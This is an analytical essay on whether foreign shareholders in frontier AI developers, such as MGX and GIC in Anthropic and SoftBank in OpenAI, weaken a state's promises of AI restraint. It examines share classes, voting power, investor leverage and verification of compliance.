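# Foreign shareholders in frontier AI developers and what a state can promise on a firm's behalf

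## What does a state promise when it promises restraint by a private AI firm?

Private companies train the most capable AI systems. Sovereign wealth funds (government-owned investment funds) from the Gulf, Singapore's state investors, the Japanese group SoftBank and Asian chip makers all hold shares in at least one of these companies. Governments have started to talk to each other about limits on AI. If those talks lead a government to promise that development on its territory will stop at a certain limit, its promise will cover companies that it does not own and that other governments partly own. The question is whether this foreign ownership makes the promise worth less.

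A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its home state is where it is legally established and does most of its work. A shareholder state is one whose government, funds or companies own shares in a developer based elsewhere. A restraint commitment is a state's promise to other states that AI development within its reach will stay inside agreed limits. Dispersed foreign ownership means holders in several countries each own a minority stake too small to control the firm.

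Diplomacy in late 2026 has moved towards commitments to restraint but has not clearly produced one. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Their statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", but the quoted passages do not limit what a company may build. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans must stay involved in major military AI decisions, though neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in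 charge of military AI*, 2026). Four days after the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

A rule about military decisions binds armed forces, which a government commands. A limit on training would bind companies.

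### State property and private parties

A state can keep a promise about its own property by giving orders to its own officials. If it promises to scrap a missile, for example, it can order its employees to scrap it. A promise to regulate private parties is harder to keep. The state needs a law that applies to them, an official with the power to enforce it, and either willing compliance or a penalty heavy enough to compel it.

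In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, states mainly promised to limit fleets that they owned. The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan agreed to limit "their respective naval armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The treaty capped replacement battleships at a total of 525,000 tons each for the American and British fleets, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also covered private shipyards, because its ban on capital ships above 35,000 tons applied to any ship built "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a signatory.

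The US government does not own the models, chips or laboratories of the leading American AI developers. President Trump has said that it might buy in ("I might. Maybe I could do that"), as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Even then, the government would own only shares in a company, and the company would still own the models, whereas a government owns its battleships directly.

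### From treaty to firm

A state's commitment to restrain private AI developers takes several steps to have an effect. The home state signs a treaty or makes a less formal promise. Its domestic law must then give someone the power to restrict developers, through a new or existing statute. An official uses that power to issue an order to a particular firm, which may comply, stall, sue or cheat. Finally, other states must believe that the firm complied, since their own restraint depends on that belief.

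The early steps can be slow even when a treaty covers state property. The five powers signed the naval treaty on 6 February 1922, and the US Senate advised ratification that March. The president did not ratify it until June 1923, and the United States deposited its ratification in August, eighteen months after the signing.

The later steps can be very fast. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received a letter in which the US government, citing national security authorities, ordered it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied the same day by switching both models off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it disputed the government's reasons and complained that the process was neither transparent nor fair.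 Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future ones, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to bring back a licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to a Reuters report carried in The Express Tribune as *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

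In this case, a government gave a frontier developer an order and the developer obeyed. Anthropic had already refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a "supply-chain risk". The company rejected the government's terms as a customer but obeyed its legal directive, which suggests that it obeyed at least partly because the directive had legal force.

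As evidence about restraint commitments, though, the case covers only the middle of the chain. No treaty required the order, and no foreign government was going to check the result. The order also concerned access to finished models, not training, and it lasted eighteen days. A limit on training might have to hold for years, while the firm's investors watched what it was losing to competitors elsewhere.

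The literature on verification addresses the last step, other states' confidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as the processes and tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage.

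*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes, however, that governments will be involved in future major AI projects, and it treats well-resourced states as the main potential cheats. On that assumption, the distinction between a government and its companies mostly disappears. When the developer is a private firm, the government may secretly allow a violation, or the firm may deceive its government as well as everyone else. Another state that detects the violation may not be able to tell which has happened.

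### What makes a commitment credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others expect its maker to keep even when that means giving up something the maker wants. Others need reassurance about a state's restraint only when the state might want to do what it promises not to do.

Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, give two main reasons why others might doubt a promise. The party making it may never have meant to keep it, or its incentives may change, so that a government that was sincere on the day it signed later finds it would gain by breaking its word. Their remedy is to take steps in advance that make the promise harder or more damaging to break. In business, a party can leave a bond with someone neutral and forfeit it on default. In monetary policy, a government can hand the decision to an independent body. Sovereign states can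 rarely bind themselves so firmly. More often they increase the political damage they would suffer from going back on their word, for instance by promising publicly to people who can punish them for it. Simmons and Danner apply this to the International Criminal Court, which states join at the risk of seeing their own leaders prosecuted. A state that commits itself in these ways gives up some of its freedom to decide, and will do so only if it gains more from being believed.

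In the case of Lutnick's letter, the Commerce Department used the same discretion to act in an afternoon and to reverse itself within three weeks. A rival government would reasonably put a low value on a restraint that one department can lift by letter, even if Americans owned every share in Anthropic.

Simmons and Danner's two reasons both concern whether a government is willing to keep its promise. When the promise depends on regulating private parties, ability matters too, because even a government that intends to keep its promise will break it if it cannot make the firm obey. Foreign shareholders might affect either the government's willingness or its ability.

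### Owning, voting and commanding

Incorporation creates a company under the law of a particular state and makes it a legal person. The company can then own assets, sign contracts, and receive orders from a court or a ministry. A share is a unit of ownership in the company, but it does not give its holder ownership of the company's models or computers. A shareholder can be a person, another company or a state. The shareholders usually elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions.

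A shareholder's economic interest is its portion of the company's value and profits. Its voting power is its portion of shareholder votes. The two often differ because companies can issue shares with many votes, one vote or none. In a company with 100 shares of equal value, for example, the founders might hold 20 shares with ten votes each, and outside investors 80 shares with one vote each. The outsiders would then have 80% of the economic interest but only about 29% of the votes (80 of 280). A foreign fund with ten of the outside shares would be entitled to a tenth of the profits but have less than 4% of the votes.

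Legal authority is a state's power to make rules for the firm and enforce them. It comes from the rules on jurisdiction rather than from owning shares. The Commerce Department did not need to own Anthropic shares to send its letter. A government whose fund owns a tenth of a company can tell the fund how to vote, but that alone gives it no power to issue the company a legal order.

Public argument about foreign money in AI tends to conflate owning a stake in a firm with having influence over it. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, points out that "a slice of Anthropic" belongs to Abu Dhabi, while the company warns the world about authoritarian governments. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but another government cannot infer from it whether the stake gives Abu Dhabi any influence over what Anthropic does, or over what Washington can make it do.

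### Five claims

A more serious version of the worry is that foreign shareholders could together weaken a promise of restraint even if none of them controls a developer. Suppose the United States promises a rival that American developers will not train models beyond a certain size. The rival sees that several governments own shares in those developers and have signed nothing. These governments paid a great deal for their shares and would lose from the restraint. They have lawyers and things Washington wants, and some have the money and electricity to host the training themselves. Together they could make restraint slower, more expensive or easier to get around, and Washington could not prevent this through a side agreement with just one of them. The rival concludes that the promise is weaker than it looks and withholds its own promise.

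The argument bundles together five claims. They call for different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Foreign owners could steer the firm. They might use votes, board seats, contract rights or the prospect of further investment to make it resist an order or drag its feet. The documents to look at are charters, shareholder agreements and voting records, along with any episode in which a foreign holder pressed for something and got it. The size of a stake settles little by itself. Qatar's state fund has put money into Anthropic more than once, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, but a repeat investment is not a record of influence.

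2. Foreign owners could put the firm beyond the law's reach. This is a legal claim, and statutes, court rulings and past orders to companies with foreign shareholders would bear on it. What matters is whether the owners' nationality changes the home state's power over the company, or whether that power rests on other facts, such as where the company exists in law and where its staff and machines are.

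3. Foreign owners could make restraint expensive through claims. They might sue in the home state's courts or use investor-state arbitration, a procedure in some treaties that lets a foreign investor claim compensation from a government before an international tribunal. Simmons and Danner count investment treaties with independent dispute settlement among the devices that make commitments credible, so a state may have tied its hands towards investors before it ever promised restraint to its rivals. To test the claim one would need to know which treaties cover which shareholders, what exceptions those treaties allow for security measures, and how much tribunals have awarded in comparable disputes.

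4. Foreign owners could sway the home government. A shareholder state might offer investment, energy or diplomatic help in return for a looser rule, and the firm itself would never come into it. Lobbying disclosures and the timing of policy changes are relevant, but this is probably the hardest claim to test. Private conversations leave few records, and a government that favours its AI industry may have plenty of domestic reasons to do so. The useful cases are those in which a government's own interests pointed to restraint and the shareholder state's did not.

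5. Foreign owners could help the work continue abroad. Diversion is the continuation of restrained work in a country that has not accepted the restraint. It takes chips, power, skilled staff and often a copy of the model, so the evidence lies in where data centres stand, what export licences allow, and who can move. It also requires a comparison with countries that own no shares at all, since a state can host a developer's computers, or buy its services, without owning any part of it.

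## Who are the foreign shareholders, and how much do they own?

SoftBank, a technology investment group, owns about 13% of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Among the foreign stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI), this appears to be the largest with a published percentage. For most of the others, the public record shows only that a fund took part in a funding round and, in a minority of cases, how much it invested.

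The figures also differ in reliability. A percentage in a prospectus is the most reliable, because a company that files a false figure with the US securities regulator faces legal liability. Announcements by companies and investors come next, then press reports. Some stakes can only be estimated from other numbers.

### Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares privately in several rounds before it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its price rose so fast that the stake a given sum bought depended heavily on the date. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. The valuation reached $965 billion in May and about $1.5 trillion at the listing. A billion dollars bought about 0.55% of Anthropic in September 2025, 0.26% in February, 0.10% in May and 0.07% in November.

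GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, led the $30 billion February round with the American fund Coatue and co-led the $65 billion round in May. Anthropic (2026) named GIC and 30 other new or returning investors when it announced the May round, but did not say how much any of them paid. The others included Temasek, Singapore's state investment company; MGX, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi; and the South Korean chip makers Samsung and SK hynix. Large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of the total, and the remaining $50 billion bought about 5.2% of the company at the May valuation. The five Asian and Gulf investors shared that 5.2% with 26 others, so none of them can have bought a large stake in that round, although some already held shares from earlier rounds.

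Even this list was incomplete. The Qatar Investment Authority is not on it, although the repeat investment that Zawya reported was in this round.

MGX owns at least about 1.5% of Anthropic, and probably well under 5%. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg News the fund had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its stake at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The gain cannot be larger than the value of the shares, so MGX must own at least 206 million of the roughly 13.3 billion shares outstanding, or about 1.5%. If MGX paid half the closing price on average, it owns about 3%. A 5% stake would have cost it about $45 billion, nearly as much as the whole $49 billion fund that it closed in the summer, and MGX had already spread that fund over 14 companies.

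Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). The only foreign buyer was TSMC Partners, an investment subsidiary of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, attributes about $10 billion to Google, $2.5 billion to AMD and $1 billion to Broadcom. This leaves about $12.5 billion for TSMC Partners, Microsoft, Nvidia and Micron together, so TSMC bought at most 1.1% of Anthropic, and presumably much less.

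The large American stakes are much bigger than the foreign ones. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neither stake carries votes. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are at least three times what MGX could plausibly own, and possibly nine times. Amazon also holds notes that it could exchange for more shares under certain conditions, which would raise its stake to 23.6%.

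Anthropic once ruled out investment from the Gulf on national security and moral grounds but later changed its mind, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). A developer can only refuse to sell its own new shares, however, and in 2024 an Abu Dhabi state company bought existing Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

### Why one fund owns parts of three rivals

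MGX has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Two Abu Dhabi institutions, the AI conglomerate G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, launched it in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another government would therefore be unwise to treat MGX as an ordinary private investor, although his two posts do not prove that the UAE government picks MGX's investments or tells it what to ask of developers.

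Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch, because it wanted a dedicated vehicle for investing in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX invests in competing developers, so it does not need to guess which one will win. In the first five months of 2026 it joined xAI's $20 billion round, co-led Anthropic's February round and OpenAI's $122 billion round, and then joined Anthropic's May round, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). It has also bought into data centres, which earn money whichever developer rents them. The strategy fits the UAE's wider plans. The government wants AI to contribute 40% of national output by 2031, according to Hancock's *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (2026).

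Because MGX has stakes in three rival developers, it would recover part of its loss if Washington stopped only one of them, since some customers would move to the other two. But a restraint commitment that covered every American developer would reduce the value of all three holdings.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

By February 2026, SoftBank had invested nearly $35 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 11%, according to quarterly results reported by Fortune (2026). Later that month it agreed to invest another $30 billion, and SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) put the expected total at $64.6 billion and the stake at about 13%. SoftBank paid in three equal instalments on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, using money from a bond issue for the last. Its November results confirmed the total and the stake, according to the Chinese news report *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (每经网, 2026).

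SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is worth about $111 billion at OpenAI's last private valuation of $852 billion. SoftBank is a listed company and not an arm of the Japanese state, so the Japanese government cannot simply instruct it as it would its own fund. Microsoft, an American company, is a larger shareholder. It owned roughly 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, before later funding rounds reduced that percentage.

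In February 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI, which turned foreign stakes in xAI into stakes in a much bigger business. Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, had invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before the merger and described itself as a "significant" minority shareholder. The merger plan valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to The Circuit's *Gulf funds build future influence in backing Elon Musk’s ventures*. If Humain's shares kept their value in the exchange, they came to about 0.24% of the combined company.

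Saudi billionaire Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's company Kingdom Holding and his private office together owned 0.63% of SpaceX before its June listing, according to The Circuit's *Gulf wealth funds poised to profit from Anthropic, SpaceX IPOs*. The Circuit also calls Mubadala "one of SpaceX's largest investors" but doesn't give the size of its stake. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX sought in its listing, a 1% stake would be worth $17.5 billion, so a holder could be among the largest investors and still own very little of the company.

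### European and Chinese developers

France would face the same question over Mistral, the Paris-based developer. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, announced in September 2025 that it was investing €1.3 billion in Mistral for a stake of about 11%. American investors, including Nvidia and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, joined the same round. ASML's percentage stake is close to SoftBank's in OpenAI but cost about a fortieth as much. MGX is also working with Mistral on a planned data-centre campus in France, but that partnership is not a shareholding in Mistral.

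Chinese AI companies have foreign shareholders too, so a Chinese promise would raise similar doubts. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, invested in the developer Zhipu in 2024. Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund separate from MGX, bought shares in MiniMax's offering as a cornerstone investor, an investor that agrees to buy before the sale opens. Cornerstone investors usually promise to keep their shares for six months, so the fund may have sold since July.

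The largest foreign holding in a Chinese company that trains advanced models is Prosus's stake in Tencent, which is mainly a games and messaging business. Prosus, a Dutch-listed investment company under South African control, owned about 23% of Tencent in 2025. Its parent first invested in 2001, long before the AI boom. Foreign investors can also own part of a Chinese developer indirectly. For example, Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, disclosed in 2024 that it held about 36% of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. China's 2026 limits on US capital may shift foreign ownership towards investors from the Gulf and the rest of Asia.

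Saudi and Emirati state money is therefore invested on both sides of the US-Chinese competition. If the US and China agreed on restraint, some of the same governments would have investments at risk in both countries.

### The holdings by developer

The table gives each holding at its latest available date. "Undisclosed" means that the announcement or report gives no amount for that holder.

| Developer | Holder and country | Type | Stake or investment | Date | Basis |
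|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MGX, UAE | State-backed fund | Gain of about $20 billion; roughly 1.5% to under 5% | Nov 2026 | Gain announced (Varghese); percentage estimated |
| Anthropic | GIC, Singapore | State fund | Undisclosed; co-led two rounds | May 2026 | Announced (Anthropic) |
| Anthropic | Temasek, Singapore | State investment company | Undisclosed | May 2026 | Announced (Anthropic) |
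| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | State fund | Undisclosed | May 2026 | Press report (Zawya) |
| Anthropic | Samsung and SK hynix, South Korea | Technology firms | Undisclosed | May 2026 | Announced (Anthropic) |
| Anthropic | TSMC Partners, Taiwan | Technology firm | Undisclosed; at most 1.1% bought | Nov 2026 | Purchase announced (Anthropic); ceiling estimated |
| *Anthropic, for comparison* | Amazon, US | Technology firm | 14.6% | Nov 2026 | Filed (Lichtenberg) |
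| *Anthropic, for comparison* | Google, US | Technology firm | 13.4% | Nov 2026 | Filed (Lichtenberg) |
| OpenAI | SoftBank, Japan | Technology investor | About 13% for $64.6 billion | Oct 2026 | Company results (每经网) |
| OpenAI | MGX, UAE | State-backed fund | Undisclosed; co-led a round | Mar 2026 | Press report (Ya Libnan) |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Kingdom Holding and Prince Alwaleed's office, Saudi Arabia | Private investors | 0.63% combined | June 2026 | Press report (The Circuit) |
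| SpaceX (xAI) | Humain, Saudi Arabia | State-backed company | $3 billion; about 0.24% | Feb 2026 | Sum reported (Hancock); percentage estimated |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Mubadala, UAE | State fund | Undisclosed | Early 2026 | Press report (The Circuit) |
| SpaceX (xAI) | MGX, UAE | State-backed fund | Undisclosed | Oct 2026 | Press report (Varghese) |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Qatar Investment Authority; Oman Investment Authority | State funds | Undisclosed; bought xAI shares | Dec 2024 | Press report (Hancock) |
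| Mistral | ASML, Netherlands | Technology firm | About 11% for €1.3 billion | Sept 2025 | Announced (ASML) |
| Zhipu | Prosperity7, Saudi Arabia | State oil company's fund | Undisclosed | 2024 | Press reports |
| MiniMax | Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, UAE | State fund | Cornerstone investor | Jan 2026 | Announced at listing |
| Tencent | Prosus, Netherlands | Technology investor | About 23% | 2025 | Company reports |

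### What a listing reveals

A stock market listing makes the largest holdings much clearer. In June, Fortune (2026) could only estimate Amazon's stake in Anthropic, at a percentage in the mid-to-high teens, and relied on court documents for Google's. Anthropic's prospectus later gave both stakes to a tenth of a percentage point.

Smaller shareholders can remain undisclosed. A company listed in the United States must name those who own more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and Hong Kong's disclosure rules also start at 5%. On the estimate above, MGX could own Anthropic shares worth tens of billions of dollars and still hold less than 5%. Large investment managers, however, must report their US-listed shares every quarter. GIC and Temasek have filed such reports for years, so their Anthropic holdings may become public in February 2027, when reports of holdings at the end of 2026 are due.

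Ownership also becomes less stable after a listing. Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public, about 8% of the company, and the buyers can resell them on any trading day. MGX bought more shares in the offering. Anthropic's share price fell from $97.17 to $88.91 on its second day of trading, which cut the value of MGX's holding by at least $1.7 billion.

The percentages can shift even before trading starts. Anthropic's preliminary filing projected 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google at an assumed price of $74, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At the final price of $83, Google's $10 billion bought about 120 million shares instead of 135 million, and Anthropic sold more shares to the public than planned.

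### Whose money is in the funds?

A fund that owns shares may have bought them with money from investors in other countries. Nagraj (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, reported that MGX's $49 billion fund attracted investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. They include other sovereign wealth funds and pension funds, according to 卜, in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, who describes it as the first time that Abu Dhabi has raised outside money on such a scale. Some of that money is already in OpenAI and xAI, according to Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. A North American investor may therefore own a small indirect stake in OpenAI through the Abu Dhabi fund. Foreign governments can also own stakes indirectly through American venture firms, which often manage money for them.

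A fund's manager normally decides when to sell and how to vote, while its clients take most of the gains and losses. Who runs the fund is therefore the first thing to check when assessing influence over a developer. Finding out who would lose money from restraint by the developer requires the client list, which funds rarely publish.

Adding up the known stakes would not give a meaningful total for foreign ownership. The figures come from different dates, and many holders have no figure. The total might also count some money twice, because Mubadala owns SpaceX shares directly and is a founding partner of MGX, which owns some too. Percentages also depend on which shares are counted. MGX's stake of at least 206 million shares is 1.5% of Anthropic's outstanding stock but only 1.1% of the company at its $1.5 trillion valuation, which evidently counts about 18 billion shares, including some that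 Anthropic has yet to issue.

A home government could learn more than the public about who owns a developer by demanding its register of shareholders. For listed shares, though, the register often lists a broker or custodian rather than the owner, and the government would have to ask one intermediary after another to identify the owner.

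## What say do their shares give them?

No foreign shareholder can outvote those who control Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX. Anthropic's founders, OpenAI's non-profit foundation and, at SpaceX, Elon Musk each have special rights that no number of ordinary shares can match. A foreign investor's most likely means of steering one of these firms is therefore money that the firm has not yet received.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

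Anthropic set out its five classes of shares in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it lists. In the table, "general votes" means votes on matters that go to shareholders at large, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Economic interest | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, funds, founders | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes in total |
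| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | None | 50.1% of general votes |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

Financial investors such as GIC and MGX probably hold Anthropic's Class A shares. The single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares together, and Anthropic can issue more Class A shares without diluting the Class F share's voting power. The company warned buyers of Class A shares that their votes would generally make no difference to the result, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

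The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, whose task is to keep Anthropic to its stated mission. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that the trust picks four of the seven directors and that the founders' share decides the election of the other three. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees own no Anthropic shares and are independent of its investors. The trustees also choose their successors, so a fund cannot get a seat on the trust by buying shares.

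The trust has no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy and works mainly through the directors it picks, as Popular AI explained in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). But under the charter in force in early October, Anthropic had to notify the trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares changed hands, according to loops in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). If managers had arranged to send a copy of such a model abroad for a foreign owner without telling the trust, they would have broken that rule.

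### What a 2% stake is worth in votes

The following example is an illustration, and the fund in it is invented. Suppose that a foreign fund owns 2% of Anthropic's equity, all of it in Class A, and that 28% of the equity is in non-voting shares, which is what Amazon's and Google's stakes add up to. Class A then makes up the remaining 72%. The fund owns 2/72 of Class A, or about 2.8%, and Class A as a whole has 49.9% of the general votes. The fund's share of those votes is

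(2 ÷ 72) × 49.9% ≈ 1.4%.

The foreign fund has no vote on the trust's four directors. Its exact share of the vote depends on which shares count as non-voting. Anthropic put Class N shares amounting to about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund, and counting those as non-voting would raise the foreign fund's share to about 1.5%.

Even 1.4% overstates the fund's say, because the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes and can outvote all the other shares combined. Class A votes decide something only if the founders fall out or leave. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide the outcome. The founders would still have a large say in that case, since Lichtenberg puts their own Class A holdings at about 240 million shares each, or about 1.7 billion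 in all, more than twice what MGX could plausibly own.

The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A would then have all the general votes, and the fund's share of those votes would double to 2.8%. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a coalition of investors would need several annual meetings to replace the directors it could vote on. A restraint commitment meant to last for decades could outlive the founders' control, but investors would still vote on only a minority of the board, because the trust's share has no expiry date and the trust would go on choosing the majority.

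Non-voting shares can also gain votes, because a Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If a foreign fund bought Amazon's entire 14.6% stake, and the purchase passed US investment screening, the fund would own about 17% of the enlarged Class A and have 8.4% of the general votes. At the listing price, those shares would cost about $160 billion.

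Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, Anthropic's main outside check. On that reading, an investor that wanted to remove the trust would have to persuade the founders and employees.

### Musk's votes and the OpenAI Foundation's board

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has a share structure that gives Elon Musk control. Its Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten, and Class B holders elect a majority of the directors. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX expected Musk to have about 82.4% of the votes after the June listing, nearly all of them through Class B, which is enough for him to choose the whole board.

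Those figures imply that SpaceX's shares carry an average of at least 3.7 votes each across both classes, so an investor with only Class A shares has a much smaller share of the votes than of the equity. Prince Alwaleed's company and private office owned 0.63% of SpaceX before the listing. If they hold Class A shares, they have less than 0.2% of the votes. A fund with ten times as many shares would have less than 2%, and Musk would not need its votes.

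The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI. It owns about 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director, under a memorandum with California's attorney general that Stokel-Walker describes. SoftBank, which owns half as much, cannot appoint any directors.

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation has a large financial stake. Its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation keeps foreign investors from running OpenAI, but it would itself lose money if OpenAI's growth were limited.

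Prosus, a Dutch-listed company, has far more formal say at Tencent than any foreign fund has at the three American developers, although its votes fall well short of a majority. Tencent has one class of ordinary shares, so Prosus's stake of about 23% carries about 23% of the votes. Two directors from the Prosus side have also sat on Tencent's board for years.

### Seats, information and vetoes

Investors without votes have influenced a frontier developer before. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The investors had no right to overrule the board. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The staff probably mattered more than the investors' pressure. Nearly all of them threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had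 offered them jobs. Microsoft is American, but a foreign investor with enough capital could in principle make the same offer.

Microsoft then took an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which let it attend meetings and read the papers but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its relationship with OpenAI. When ASML bought its 11% of Mistral, it got a similar seat on the developer's strategic committee, which is advisory.

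Before the listing, holders of Anthropic's voting preferred shares, the type that venture firms and funds usually buy, elected one of its seven directors. In October that director was Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the American venture firm Spark Capital. Foreign funds with such shares could vote in that election, but only alongside many other investors. The trust and the founders now elect all the directors between them, so outside investors gave up their guaranteed seat at the listing, when the company's value was at its highest.

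Anthropic's investors may once have had a veto as well. As loops notes, earlier versions of the company's charter required certain matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. The trust's four directors make up 57% of a full board of seven, so they would have needed either a fifth vote or the approval of the investors' director. Anthropic kept the list of matters secret and later dropped the rule. If the list included large changes to the business, the investors' director could have had real power over a decision to slow down. But one American investor held that power, and the charter gave no foreign fund its own.

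Investors can also have rights to information. Agreements with early investors commonly entitle the larger ones to see accounts and budgets, though these rights often end when a company lists. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that the exhibits to Anthropic's filing include an investors' rights agreement. A government fund that saw a developer's budget might learn of a large training run before the public did, and might even spot a violation of a restraint commitment. But that knowledge would not give the fund any power to start or stop the run.

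The strongest contractual leverage in those exhibits belongs to American companies. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out. If a limit on training held down Anthropic's sales, it could miss those targets, which would give Google leverage over the company even though Google's shares carry no votes. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for its chips, at 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract defines as a breach period. None of this depends on foreign ownership, since a developer with only American shareholders could have signed the same contracts.

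### The next investment

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the leverage of foreign investors in a message to staff about the company's plans to seek money from the UAE and Qatar, which WIRED obtained and published in July 2025. He wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He disliked authoritarian rulers profiting from the company's success but thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from it.

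His argument depended on a distinction between a passive stake and leverage. A purely financial investment would pay Gulf governments a return without giving them control. Large training clusters on their territory would give them control of part of the AI supply chain, which they could use for military advantage or to pressure democracies. He admitted that the distinction was not always clear. An investor that might join later rounds has some soft power, he wrote, because the company will find it harder to refuse its other requests. He proposed raising as much as possible while refusing any such requests.

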